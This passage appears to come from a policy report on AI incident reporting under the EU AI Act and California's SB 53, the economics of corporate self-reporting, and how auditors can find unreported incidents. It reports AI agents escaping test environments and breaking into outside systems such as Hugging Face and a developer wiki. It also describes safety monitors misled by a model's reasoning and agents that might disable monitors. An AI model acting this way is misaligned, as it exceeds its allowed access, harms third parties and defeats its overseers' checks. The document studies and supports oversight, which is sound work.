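A single serious injury meets the definition, whatever the system did to cause it, so the definition covers many ordinary harms that SB 53 leaves out. But it has no equivalent of SB 53's deception category. If a model deceives its developer and none of the four outcomes results, the developer does not have to report the deception.

According to DLA Piper, the Act leaves many terms in the definition undefined or vague, and companies have criticised the confusion this causes for anyone building a reporting system. For example, the Act does not say how much property damage is serious. The definition also refers to AI systems, while Article 55 regulates the models inside them.

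The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September 2025, took comments until 7 November, and still presented the text as a draft at the end of May 2026. The draft clarifies definitions and gives examples. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft assumes one system causes one incident on one occasion. Their example is pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and pushed prices up without explicit coordination. Each provider in such a case could reasonably say that its own system had not malfunctioned, and none would report.

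### Deadlines

Article 55 requires providers to report "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. The specific deadlines are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can choose to follow to show that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Meta has not signed, so it has the same duty to report but no fixed deadline.

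Article 73 has its own deadlines, which mostly match the Code's.

| Outcome | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |
| Follow-up | Complete report after an incomplete first one, no fixed date | Update every 4 weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution |

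Article 73 also sets a two-day limit for a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

The deadlines in the table are the latest a provider may report. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must normally report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The deadline is counted from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident or, where applicable, the day the deployer (an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or a bank) does. A provider therefore cannot always gain time by remaining unaware of an incident, since the deadline may be counted from the day a customer learns of it.

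The Code's deadlines run from the day the company learns that its own model was involved. With AI agents, that day can be much later than the incident, because a victim may notice an attack but not know whose agent carried it out. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends requiring more reliable ways to trace agents to their developers.

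The Code requires much more detail than California's "short and plain statement". Signatories must describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's role and their response, and later add a root cause analysis. They must keep this documentation for at least five years. They can combine several similar incidents in one report, so the AI Office may receive fewer reports than the number of incidents companies have disclosed.

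### Overlap with other reporting laws

A single event can trigger several EU reporting duties. Suppose a power company develops its own AI control system, and an attack on the system cuts off electricity and exposes customer records. EU cybersecurity law requires an early warning within 24 hours, and data protection law requires a notification within 72 hours. Article 73 requires a report within two days if the disruption is serious and irreversible. Each report may go to a different authority.

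Two exceptions in Article 73 reduce the duplication. The AI Act requires providers of some high-risk systems to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations if another EU law already imposes an equivalent reporting duty on them. The same limit applies to AI in medical devices. The Act does not list the equivalent laws, and the Commission asked for examples of overlap with other regimes when it consulted on the draft guidance.

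These exceptions save companies work but spread the records across several registers. If an AI diagnostic tool injures a patient, the report goes to the medical-device regulator under device law. Anyone who counted only AI Act reports would miss the injury. An official estimating how complete the reporting is would have to combine the registers, as the Norwegian researchers did for workplace deaths.

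### What applies in December 2026

Article 55 is fully in force. Soares notes that the duties on providers of general-purpose models began in 2025, but the Commission could investigate and fine providers only from 2 August 2026. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI already had to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not yet compel it to hand over documents.

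Article 73 has a start date of 2 August 2026, but the most natural reading is that providers will owe no reports under it until December 2027. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which are in a different chapter of the Act, have been delayed. The delay comes from the digital omnibus, a set of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026 and that took effect on 27 July. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of August 2026. Regulated products that contain high-risk AI have until 2 August 2028.

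Nobody can measure how well companies comply with Article 73, because its requirements do not apply yet. All the European evidence on AI incident reporting so far comes from Article 55.

### What the AI Office can demand

According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, the AI Office's main tool since 2025 has been talks with companies, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, and it uses formal powers when these are not enough. Those powers escalate in three steps.

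1. **Documents and information (Article 91).** The Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires providers to keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request has to state its legal basis and purpose, identify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.
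2. **Evaluation of the model (Article 92).** If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also open an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.
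3. **Corrective measures (Article 93).** The Commission can require the provider to reduce a risk, and in serious cases restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 lets officials search a provider's offices or interview its engineers. According to Mondaq, Article 75a gives the AI Office those powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Officials might therefore be able to question staff when investigating a chatbot as a product, but not when investigating an incident that involved only the underlying model.

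It is not entirely clear how binding the AI Office's first requests were. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office titled them "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, under the rules for AI systems a company can ignore a simple request, but officials can fine it for a misleading reply. For general-purpose models, Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with an Article 91 request, so a provider that ignored one because of its title would be taking a considerable risk.

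The AI Office also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit has a staff of 36, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

### What national authorities can demand

National authorities will have stronger powers over high-risk systems once the delayed rules apply. Under Article 74, a provider must give them full access to its documentation and to the data it used to train, validate and test the system, as far as they need it for their work. They can also obtain the source code, but only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and other checks have failed or proved insufficient.

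Training data and source code show how a company built a system, which helps an investigator explain a known failure. To discover an unreported failure, the investigator needs records of the system in use. Articles 19 and 21 of the Act require providers of high-risk systems to keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, and to hand them over when an authority makes a reasoned request. An authority that asks after six months may find that the logs no longer exist.

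Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products, also lets authorities open investigations on their own initiative, enter business premises to obtain evidence and carry out unannounced inspections. A national inspector could make an unannounced visit to the maker of a recruitment tool, sample its customer complaints and check whether any described a reportable incident. The AI Office has no comparable power over developers of frontier models.

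Article 73 also protects some of the evidence. After an incident, a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. SB 53 has no such rule. This protection matters most once a provider has acknowledged an incident, because an authority that does not know about the incident cannot tell whether anyone has changed the system.

### Fines

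The Act treats failing to report and giving a misleading answer as separate violations. For a provider with €10 billion in annual worldwide turnover, the maximum fines are as follows.

| Violation | Legal maximum, whichever is higher | Maximum for this provider |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting a serious incident under Article 55 | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €300 million |
| Ignoring an Article 91 request, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €15 million or 3% | €300 million |
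| Giving a national authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information about a high-risk system | €7.5 million or 1% | €100 million |
| Not reporting a serious incident under Article 73 | No explicit EU figure | Depends on national law |

Article 101 sets the first two maximums and Article 99 the third. Article 73 has no figure because the Act, as adopted in 2024, does not name it in Article 99's list of provisions whose breach can cost 3% of turnover. The list does name Article 16, which requires providers to have a quality management system, including procedures for reporting incidents. An authority could argue that a provider that failed to report an incident had no working procedure, and seek a fine of up to €300 million. Otherwise the fine depends on each member state's own law.

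For a large company, these sums are hundreds of times SB 53's maximum of $1 million. The two regimes also have different penalties for false answers. If a national authority asks about a suspected breach that could bring this provider a €300 million fine, a misleading reply adds at most €100 million, and only if the authority discovers it. A provider that expects a truthful answer to expose the breach may decide that lying is worth the risk. A general-purpose model provider could be fined another €300 million for a misleading reply.

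### What an information request can find

An information request can force a company to answer questions about incidents it has not reported. For example, if the AI Office asks a developer to list every time in the past year that its models entered an outside computer system without permission, the developer must answer, and the Commission can fine it for leaving an incident out.

Officials can ask that question without knowing of a particular incident, but they have to name the right category. A request for "serious incidents" would return only the events the company had already classified as serious, so it would be more useful to ask for the events it had considered and rejected. Many of those records should exist. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Code refers in three places to "near misses", a term the Act does not use.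 Signatories have to take near misses into account when they identify risks and decide whether to revise their safety documents. The AI Office could ask for that material and compare it with the reports it has received.

The answer to even a well-aimed question depends on how thoroughly the company searches. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* recounts that after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Without such a review, an honest company could have answered the AI Office's question with "none". Officials can make this mistake less likely by specifying which logs and dates to search, but only if they know what logs the company keeps.

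Testing a model under Article 92 might show that it readily escapes from test environments, which would give evaluators good reason to doubt a provider that had reported no escapes. But testing would not show what the model's agents did in a particular month, because that information is in the activity logs.

A provider also answers only for its own models. Article 91 covers providers of general-purpose models, so the AI Office cannot use it to obtain logs from a software registry that someone else's agents attacked. The office has to rely on the victim to come forward. The public complaints tool it launched in August is little help, because it excludes complaints about general-purpose model obligations, including those in Article 55 (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). Companies that build on another firm's model can complain about that firm through a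 separate channel, and insiders can use an anonymous whistleblower tool.

### The incidents of 2026

The AI Office had an early chance to see how companies interpret Article 55. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their agents' intrusions before announcing them publicly, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI also filed a formal incident report on the Hugging Face breach. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. California decided that its own law did not require a report, as described earlier.

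OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. If its account is right, there was probably nothing to report. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly.

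Press accounts disagree about whether OpenAI reported a third incident at all. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems took over DseWiki, a German site for software developers, and used it as a message board. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). When asked about the incident on 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, and several outlets took him to mean a report on the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The quoted part of Regnier's answer does not specify which incident he meant, so he may have been referring to the one involving Hugging Face.

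Regnier also declined to say when the report had arrived. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI reported one of the best-documented AI incidents of the year, or whether it did so on time. Hennis believes OpenAI did report it but doubts that it had to, since nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed and the damage to a dormant website was slight. He suggests that the Code made filing easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

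The AI Office sent its first information requests in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler and the 29th according to Mondaq. More than 30 went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In a smaller set, the Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models in use.

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received safety requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both had voluntarily handed over documents on the summer's incidents and that the AI Office judged them insufficient. One question was whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. By mid-October the Commission had not announced any violations or fines.

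OpenAI and Anthropic may have a strong legal defence, because the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Their agents broke into other organisations during internal evaluations, so some lawyers think the Act does not apply. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told Euronews the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If a court agreed with the lawyers, providers could refuse to answer questions about such incidents. Even on the Commission's reading, the Act would probably not cover a model that escaped its test environment but stayed inside its developer's network.

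## Economic theory of when a company will report

A company that knows of an incident can report it or stay silent. The simplest economic model assumes that it does whichever costs less. Let *c* be the cost of reporting, mostly lost business and lawsuits. Let *p* be the detection probability, the chance that an authority learns of an incident the company did not report, and let *F* be the total penalty the company then pays. The company reports if

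*c* < *p* × *F*

A company will report an incident if disclosing it would cost less than the expected penalty for staying silent, which is the penalty multiplied by the probability of detection. SB 53 caps the penalty for a missing report at $1 million, so a company facing the maximum penalty and a 10% chance of detection would expect to lose $100,000 by staying silent. It would report an incident that cost $20,000 to disclose, but not one that cost $200,000. If disclosure would cost $50 million, the company would stay silent even if it were certain to be caught, because it would lose only $1 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million to make the company report that incident.

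### A lower penalty for those who report

The economist Gary Becker laid the basis for this model in 1968. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) summarise his argument that catching every offender is too expensive, so a government does better to catch some and raise the penalty to compensate. A $1 million fine that offenders pay one time in ten deters as well as a $100,000 fine that they always pay, and it requires far fewer inspections. In *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, Harford (1987) extended this kind of analysis to a firm whose regulator could not perfectly enforce either its pollution limits or its reporting duties.

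Malik in 1993 and Kaplow and Shavell in 1994, working independently, added self-reporting to the theory of law enforcement. In Kaplow and Shavell's version, an authority inspects a share *p* of the population, and an offender it catches pays a penalty *s*. An offender who reports pays a smaller penalty *r*, so offenders report if *r* is no more than *p* × *s*. If the authority sets *r* equal to *p* × *s*, all offenders report. Deterrence stays the same because the expected penalty for an offence is still *p* × *s*, but the authority no longer has to inspect anyone who has reported.

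Suppose that 200 of 1,000 companies have had an incident, the penalty is $1 million and each inspection costs $50,000. An authority that inspects 10% of the companies spends $5 million and finds about 20 of the 200. If it charges only $100,000 to companies that report, all 200 report. It then inspects 10% of the other 800 for $4 million, so it spends $1 million less and learns of ten times as many incidents.

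The discount should be larger when detection is less likely. If the probability of detection is 10%, reporters should pay 90% less than those the authority catches, but if it is 80%, they should pay only 20% less. Kaplow and Shavell observed that real discounts were often modest even where offenders had a good chance of escaping. They also found that how much confessions save on enforcement depends on how the authority works. If it already knows about an incident and is looking for the culprit, as when unidentified agents attack a website, a confession ends the search. If it has to post officers to watch for violations, confessions may save nothing.

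An authority that offers lower penalties for self-reporting still needs a credible threat of inspection. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000), an evaluation of a US environmental policy, concludes that self-policing reduces inspection costs but does not eliminate them. Cal OES has no power to inspect under SB 53, so it cannot make that threat and has no inspection costs to reduce.

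California also has little to discount, because SB 53 penalises a company for failing to report an incident and not for having one, so *r* is already zero. The harm a company risks by reporting comes from customers, courts and other authorities. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI told the state Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and the office then cited those cases in its lawsuit against the company. OpenAI may not have volunteered the information, since the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) shows that the office had demanded answers about security incidents several weeks before it sued. Even so, another developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that answering frankly harms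 the company.

### What would make silence more expensive

The basic inequality makes silence look slightly too attractive. If the incident comes out anyway, the company loses the customers and faces the lawsuits it was trying to avoid, and it may lose more customers because it hid the incident. Call this extra reputational loss *R*. The company then reports if

*c* < *p* × (*c* + *F* + *R*)

The table applies this version to an incident that would cost $50 million to report. All the figures are illustrative.

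| What the company pays if an authority discovers its silence, besides the $50 million | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| One $1 million fine | 98% |
| $1 million for each of 20 incidents, which would cost $50 million to report together | 71% |
| A fine of 10% of a $1 billion computing bill | 33% |
| One $1 million fine and $200 million in business lost over the concealment | 20% |
| A fine of 3% of $10 billion in yearly revenue | 14% |
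| $1 million for each day of a year's silence | 12% |

The rule for counting violations can matter more than the amount per violation. SB 53's cap applies "per violation", and the law firm Morrison Foerster mentions no daily penalty in its summary. In its consumer protection suit against OpenAI, California seeks only $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000. If it counted one for each of a million users misled by a false safety claim, they would owe $5 billion.

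Fines can also grow with the size of the company or its model. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The EU's fine of 3% of turnover similarly grows with the size of the company.

The cost of a court order has no fixed maximum. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. An order that delayed a model earning $200 million a month by three months would cost $600 million. But such an order punishes the unsafe conduct, so a company that reports an incident may face it too, in which case it raises *c* as well as the cost of being caught. To encourage reporting,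 prosecutors and judges would have to be more lenient with companies that came forward.

An executive may lose a bonus or a job by reporting an incident, while the company pays any fine for not reporting it. Personal liability can change the executive's incentives. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, cite a 1989 California statute that makes managers personally liable if they fail to report certain violations. This gives managers something to lose by staying silent, but also a reason to avoid learning about incidents.

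The detection probability differs greatly between incidents. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, so an outsider already knew about the attack. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies have often disclosed agents' escapes weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them. An agent that disables a monitor inside its developer's own network leaves no outside victim to complain. If the detection probability for such an incident is 1%, and reporting it would cost $50 million, the fine and the reputational loss together would have to exceed $4.95 billion for reporting to be the less expensive choice.

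### The incentive not to look

A company can also choose to stay ignorant. If it searches its own records, it may find problems it can fix, but it also creates evidence that an authority can use against it. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) gives the example of the brewer Coors in Colorado. A costly internal review found that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol into the air. Coors told the state, which sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about otherwise.

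*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) analysed the problem for companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. Arlen and Kraakman illustrate it with a company that pays a fine *F* whenever the government catches one of its employees breaking the law, however hard the company tried to prevent it. Without monitoring, employees commit five offences, and the government has a one-in-five chance of detecting each. The company expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × *F*, or *F*. With monitoring, employees commit only three offences, but the chance of detection rises to one in two because investigators can obtain the company's records. The company then expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × *F*, or 1.5*F*, plus the cost of monitoring.

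Monitoring has prevented two offences but left the company worse off. A larger fine would make it worse off still, because its extra liability is proportional to *F*. Monitoring benefits the company only if it prevents enough offences to outweigh the higher chance of being caught for the rest. The same reasoning applies to a developer that monitors AI agents, if it is liable for whatever they do.

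Pfaff and Sanchirico show that the incentive to investigate is too weak even when the harm can be repaired. In one of their examples, an authority detects a harm with a probability of 30% if the company has investigated it and 15% if it has not. Suppose the harm is $30 million. For a company that knows about the harm to repair it whenever that costs less than $30 million, the fine has to be $100 million, which makes the expected fine $30 million. But a company that hasn't investigated expects to pay only $15 million. If the repair costs $20 million, society would gain $10 million from it, minus the cost of investigating. The company doesn't investigate, because it would be spending $20 million on the repair to avoid an expected fine of $15 million.

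If the repair would cost $40 million, the company would leave the harm in place whether or not it looked for it. Looking would only double its expected fine, from $15 million to $30 million.

### Making it worthwhile to look

Arlen and Kraakman's main remedy is a duty to monitor. If a company that monitors properly owes nothing for the offences that still occur, the evidence its monitoring produces no longer adds to its liability. In their example, a company that ignores the duty expects to pay *F*, so it will monitor if monitoring costs less than *F*. For AI, the duty would have to include keeping activity logs, because an authority could not otherwise check whether the company had monitored. Logs cost money to store, and many contain users' private conversations.

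Courts also have to decide how much monitoring is enough. Companies will monitor too little if the standard is too low and waste money if it is too high, and a vague standard can cause either mistake. Arlen and Kraakman still prefer a poorly specified duty to a rule that may lead companies not to monitor at all. But if compliance removed all liability, companies would not pay for the harm they caused and would do too much of the dangerous activity. Arlen and Kraakman therefore recommend heavy penalties, with a reduction for companies that monitor, investigate and report. A company that met all its duties would still owe a penalty equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection.

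Another approach is to protect companies that find and disclose their own violations. Under a 1995 policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency waived the punitive part of a fine if a company found a violation through systematic audits, disclosed it within 10 days and corrected it within 60, among other conditions. A company that found the violation another way could get 75% off the punitive part. Pilots who report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System also get some protection. But the environmental policy excluded violations that had caused or might cause serious harm. An AI policy with that exclusion would leave out nearly every incident that SB 53 requires companies to report.

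Some US states went further and made companies' environmental audits confidential. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), a study of the federal policy, explains that opponents in court could not demand the audit documents or use them as evidence. This makes a company more willing to look for its own violations, but people it has injured may be unable to prove their case.

Guerrero and Innes compared the effects of such laws on industries across US states from 1989 to 2003. Confidentiality and limited immunity from penalties tended to reduce both toxic pollution and government inspections. Sweeping immunity increased both, because companies had less reason to prevent pollution. Factories differ from AI developers in many ways, but the result is a good reason to protect reporting without excusing the incident.

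Authorities could also fine companies more for harms they failed to look for. In the example with a harm of $30 million, the fine would be $100 million for a company that had investigated and $200 million for one that had not. Both would then expect to pay $30 million, so a company would gain nothing by staying ignorant. But an authority rarely knows how hard a company looked.

Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest inferring whether a company investigated from how the violation came to light. An investigation leaves documents behind, so an authority that finds the violation through those documents should impose a lower fine. In their numerical example, 70% of detections at companies that investigated involve a revealing document, compared with 20% at the others. The expected fines balance if the authority charges one and a third times the harm when it has such a document and eight times the harm otherwise.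 (The article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but the expected fines do not balance at that figure.) The same rule would favour an AI developer whose own investigation notes described the incident over one whose incident surfaced only through a victim. It would need safeguards against companies planting harmless-looking notes. It would also need good statistics on how authorities detect incidents, which nobody has for AI.

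### Reporting too much

High penalties can also produce too many reports. A company that is unsure whether an event is reportable will compare the cost of filing with the expected penalty for not filing. Let *q* be the chance that an authority would judge the event reportable. The company files if *c* < *q* × *p* × *F*. With a fine (*F*) of €300 million, a detection probability (*p*) of 10% and a filing cost (*c*) of €5,000, it should file whenever *q* exceeds one in 6,000, so a cautious company would report almost everything.

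Trivial events cost the least to disclose, so companies start reporting those first as penalties rise. Suppose a legislature raises the expected cost of not reporting from $100,000 to $30 million. Companies will report many more minor faults, but they will still hide an incident that would cost $50 million to disclose. The number of reports could therefore rise sharply without including the most important incidents.

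Reports that do arrive may go unread. If an authority receives 1,000 reports, of which 20 are serious, and has time to examine only 100 but cannot tell which are serious before examining them, it will examine about two of the serious ones. Some companies may want their serious violations to be missed. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a company might disclose its lesser violations to divert attention from the worst, and that a company that had not investigated at all might invent moderate violations for the same purpose.

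An authority can limit excessive reporting by defining reportable events clearly. Kaplow and Shavell note that acts below some threshold of harm may not be worth reporting, because each report costs something to process. For AI, a threshold based on harm already done would exclude near misses. A short form for near misses and a longer one for serious incidents would let the authority collect reports of both, although officials would still have to check that companies used the right form.

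### Where the assumptions fail

The model treats a company as one person who weighs costs correctly, but the people who notice, classify and file incidents have different things to lose. Arlen and Kraakman point out that managers of public companies bear much of the cost of preventing misconduct but don't directly pay the company's penalties, and may have left by the time it comes to light. They also cite evidence that people respond more to a likely small penalty than to an unlikely large one. A 50% chance of a $2 million fine may therefore influence staff more than a 1% chance of a $100 million fine, although both cost $1 million on average.

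People also report for reasons that have nothing to do with penalties. In *Deterring Corporate Crime*, Arlen and Kornhauser (2022) argue that laws deter people inside companies partly by expressing social and ethical norms. An engineer who thinks hiding an incident is wrong may insist on reporting it even when staying silent would save the company money. But Arlen and Kornhauser maintain that the law can deter through norms, as well as through sanctions, only if governments detect misconduct reliably.

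Neither the company nor the regulator knows the probability that an unreported incident will be detected. A company has to guess how many victims, researchers or employees might expose it, and Kaplow and Shavell list underestimating the risk of detection among the reasons people fail to report. For a regulator that has discovered five unreported incidents, the detection probability is 50% if there were ten unreported incidents in all and 5% if there were a hundred. The regulator would need to know how many incidents went unreported to calculate the right fine or discount.

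The model also fails when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. In Kaplow and Shavell's analysis, the largest possible penalty is the offender's wealth. SB 53's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage is a thousand times its maximum fine. If the probability of detection is 10%, the penalty for $1 billion in damage would have to be $10 billion for the company to bear the full cost. A company worth $5 billion could not pay that, and if the damages alone would bankrupt it, a further fine for silence adds no deterrence. Arlen and Kraakman note that a penalty for neglecting a specific duty can work better when insolvency is a risk. A developer that fails to report a near miss is usually still solvent, so a fine for not reporting can influence it before a catastrophe happens.

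## How audits find omissions, and experiments that tested them

Audits can make an authority more likely to discover an unreported incident, but only if the auditor looks for incidents the company left out. An auditor who examines only the filed reports could confirm that they are all accurate and still learn nothing about unreported incidents.

Financial auditors use different tests for false entries and missing ones. In vouching, an auditor picks entries from the sales ledger and looks for the matching delivery notes, to check that the recorded sales are genuine. In tracing, the auditor picks delivery notes and looks for the matching ledger entries, to check that no sales are missing. A sample of ledger entries can never include a sale that nobody entered, so the search for missing sales has to start from other records.

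For AI incidents, those source records are activity logs, network records, alerts, staff messages and transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a run. Lists compiled by outsiders are not always a good substitute. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had managed to reach two of the three organisations its Claude models had broken into, and neither had noticed. An auditor who asked victims for their records would have found nothing, but the evidence was in Anthropic's own transcripts.

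### A procedure for AI developers

An audit for missing incident reports could proceed in six steps.

1. List every system that records what the company's models do, including in training, evaluations, internal use, products and tests run by contractors.
2. Order the company to preserve those records before telling it which dates or events the audit will examine.
3. Search the records for signs of an incident, such as connections to outside systems, stolen passwords or disabled monitors.
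4. Decide whether each flagged event meets the legal definition, without first seeing how the company classified it.
5. Compare the resulting list with the company's filings. For each unreported incident, establish who knew of it and when.
6. Have a second team repeat the search and classification on a random sample of records, as a back-check.

Mistakes in the list of systems are especially damaging because no later step can correct them. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 evaluation runs but omitted a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, so reading the 141,000 more carefully would not have found it. An auditor can check the list against records the company keeps for other purposes. If the company paid for 10 million hours of computing and the logged runs account for only 9 million, the auditor should ask what used the rest.

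The auditor needs to classify events independently because the same transcript can support different conclusions. In July 2026, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning that the models had mostly misunderstood their situation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified their actions and had behaved recklessly. A duty to report can depend on such a judgment, as it does in SB 53's deception category, so the auditor needs more than a company's summary.

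Auditors will need AI to search millions of transcripts, but the audited model's reasoning can mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the target was a simulation. Auditors can reduce this risk by also searching for actions, such as publishing a software package, regardless of the model's stated reasons.

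### How large a sample the auditor needs

Suppose a company has *N* records, of which *m* show incidents it did not report, and an auditor reads *n* records at random. The probability that the sample misses any particular one of the *m* is 1 − *n*/*N*. The probability that it misses all of them is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*m*, so the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*m*

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs, and in six of them a model gained access to a real organisation's systems. If an outside auditor had read 1,000 randomly chosen runs, the chance of finding at least one of the six would have been 1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)^6, or about 4%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have had to read about 55,400 runs. In each run that led to an incident, the model worked for between 10 and 34 hours, so reading even one transcript could take a long time.

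An auditor who found one of the six runs would still have missed two of the three incidents. Four runs attacked the same organisation, and the other two incidents each occurred in a single run. The table shows the auditor's chances under the same formula.

| Runs read at random | At least one of the six runs | A particular single-run incident | All three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 0.7% | Almost zero |
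| 10,000 | 36% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 55,400 | 95% | 39% | 13% |
| 134,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 90% |

A clean sample is also weak evidence that a company has nothing to report. If an auditor reads *n* records and finds no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 1,000 clean runs, that upper limit is 0.3%, or about 420 affected runs among the 141,006.

### Searching for likely incidents

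When incidents are this rare, an auditor has to search for them deliberately. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic did so in a much wider review of roughly 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and no others of similar or greater severity. A random sample would have needed about 167 million transcripts for a 95% chance of including at least one of the seven.

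Anthropic's search is close to a completeness test, but the company audited itself, using its own model as the reviewer. A search also finds only the kinds of incident it is designed to find. If an agent had disabled a monitor inside Anthropic's network without contacting any outside system, the scan for internet access might not have flagged the transcript.

The search found the four known incidents again, which is mildly reassuring. A search that catches only half of all incidents would catch all four about 6% of the time. But Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than unknown ones.

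An auditor could measure how much a search misses by planting fake incidents in the records. This resembles a contract the economist David Rahman proposed in 2012, in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether the person monitoring it reports the change. If the auditor plants 60 varied incidents and the search finds them all, the search probably catches at least 95% of incidents like those, but it might still miss kinds of incidents that the auditor didn't plant.

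Random sampling becomes useful again once a search has produced a shorter list. Suppose a company flagged 2,000 events and decided that none was reportable, but 20 of them were. An auditor who rechecked the classification of a random sample of 300 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of the 20.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A search of the logs is only as reliable as the logs. A company can make later changes to them detectable with a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from data. Changing even one letter of the data produces a completely different hash.

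In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. To hide the edit, that person would have to recalculate every later entry. If the company sends the regulator the newest hash every day, a rewritten log will not match the hashes the regulator already holds. The hashes give away no secrets, because nobody can practically reconstruct the log from them.

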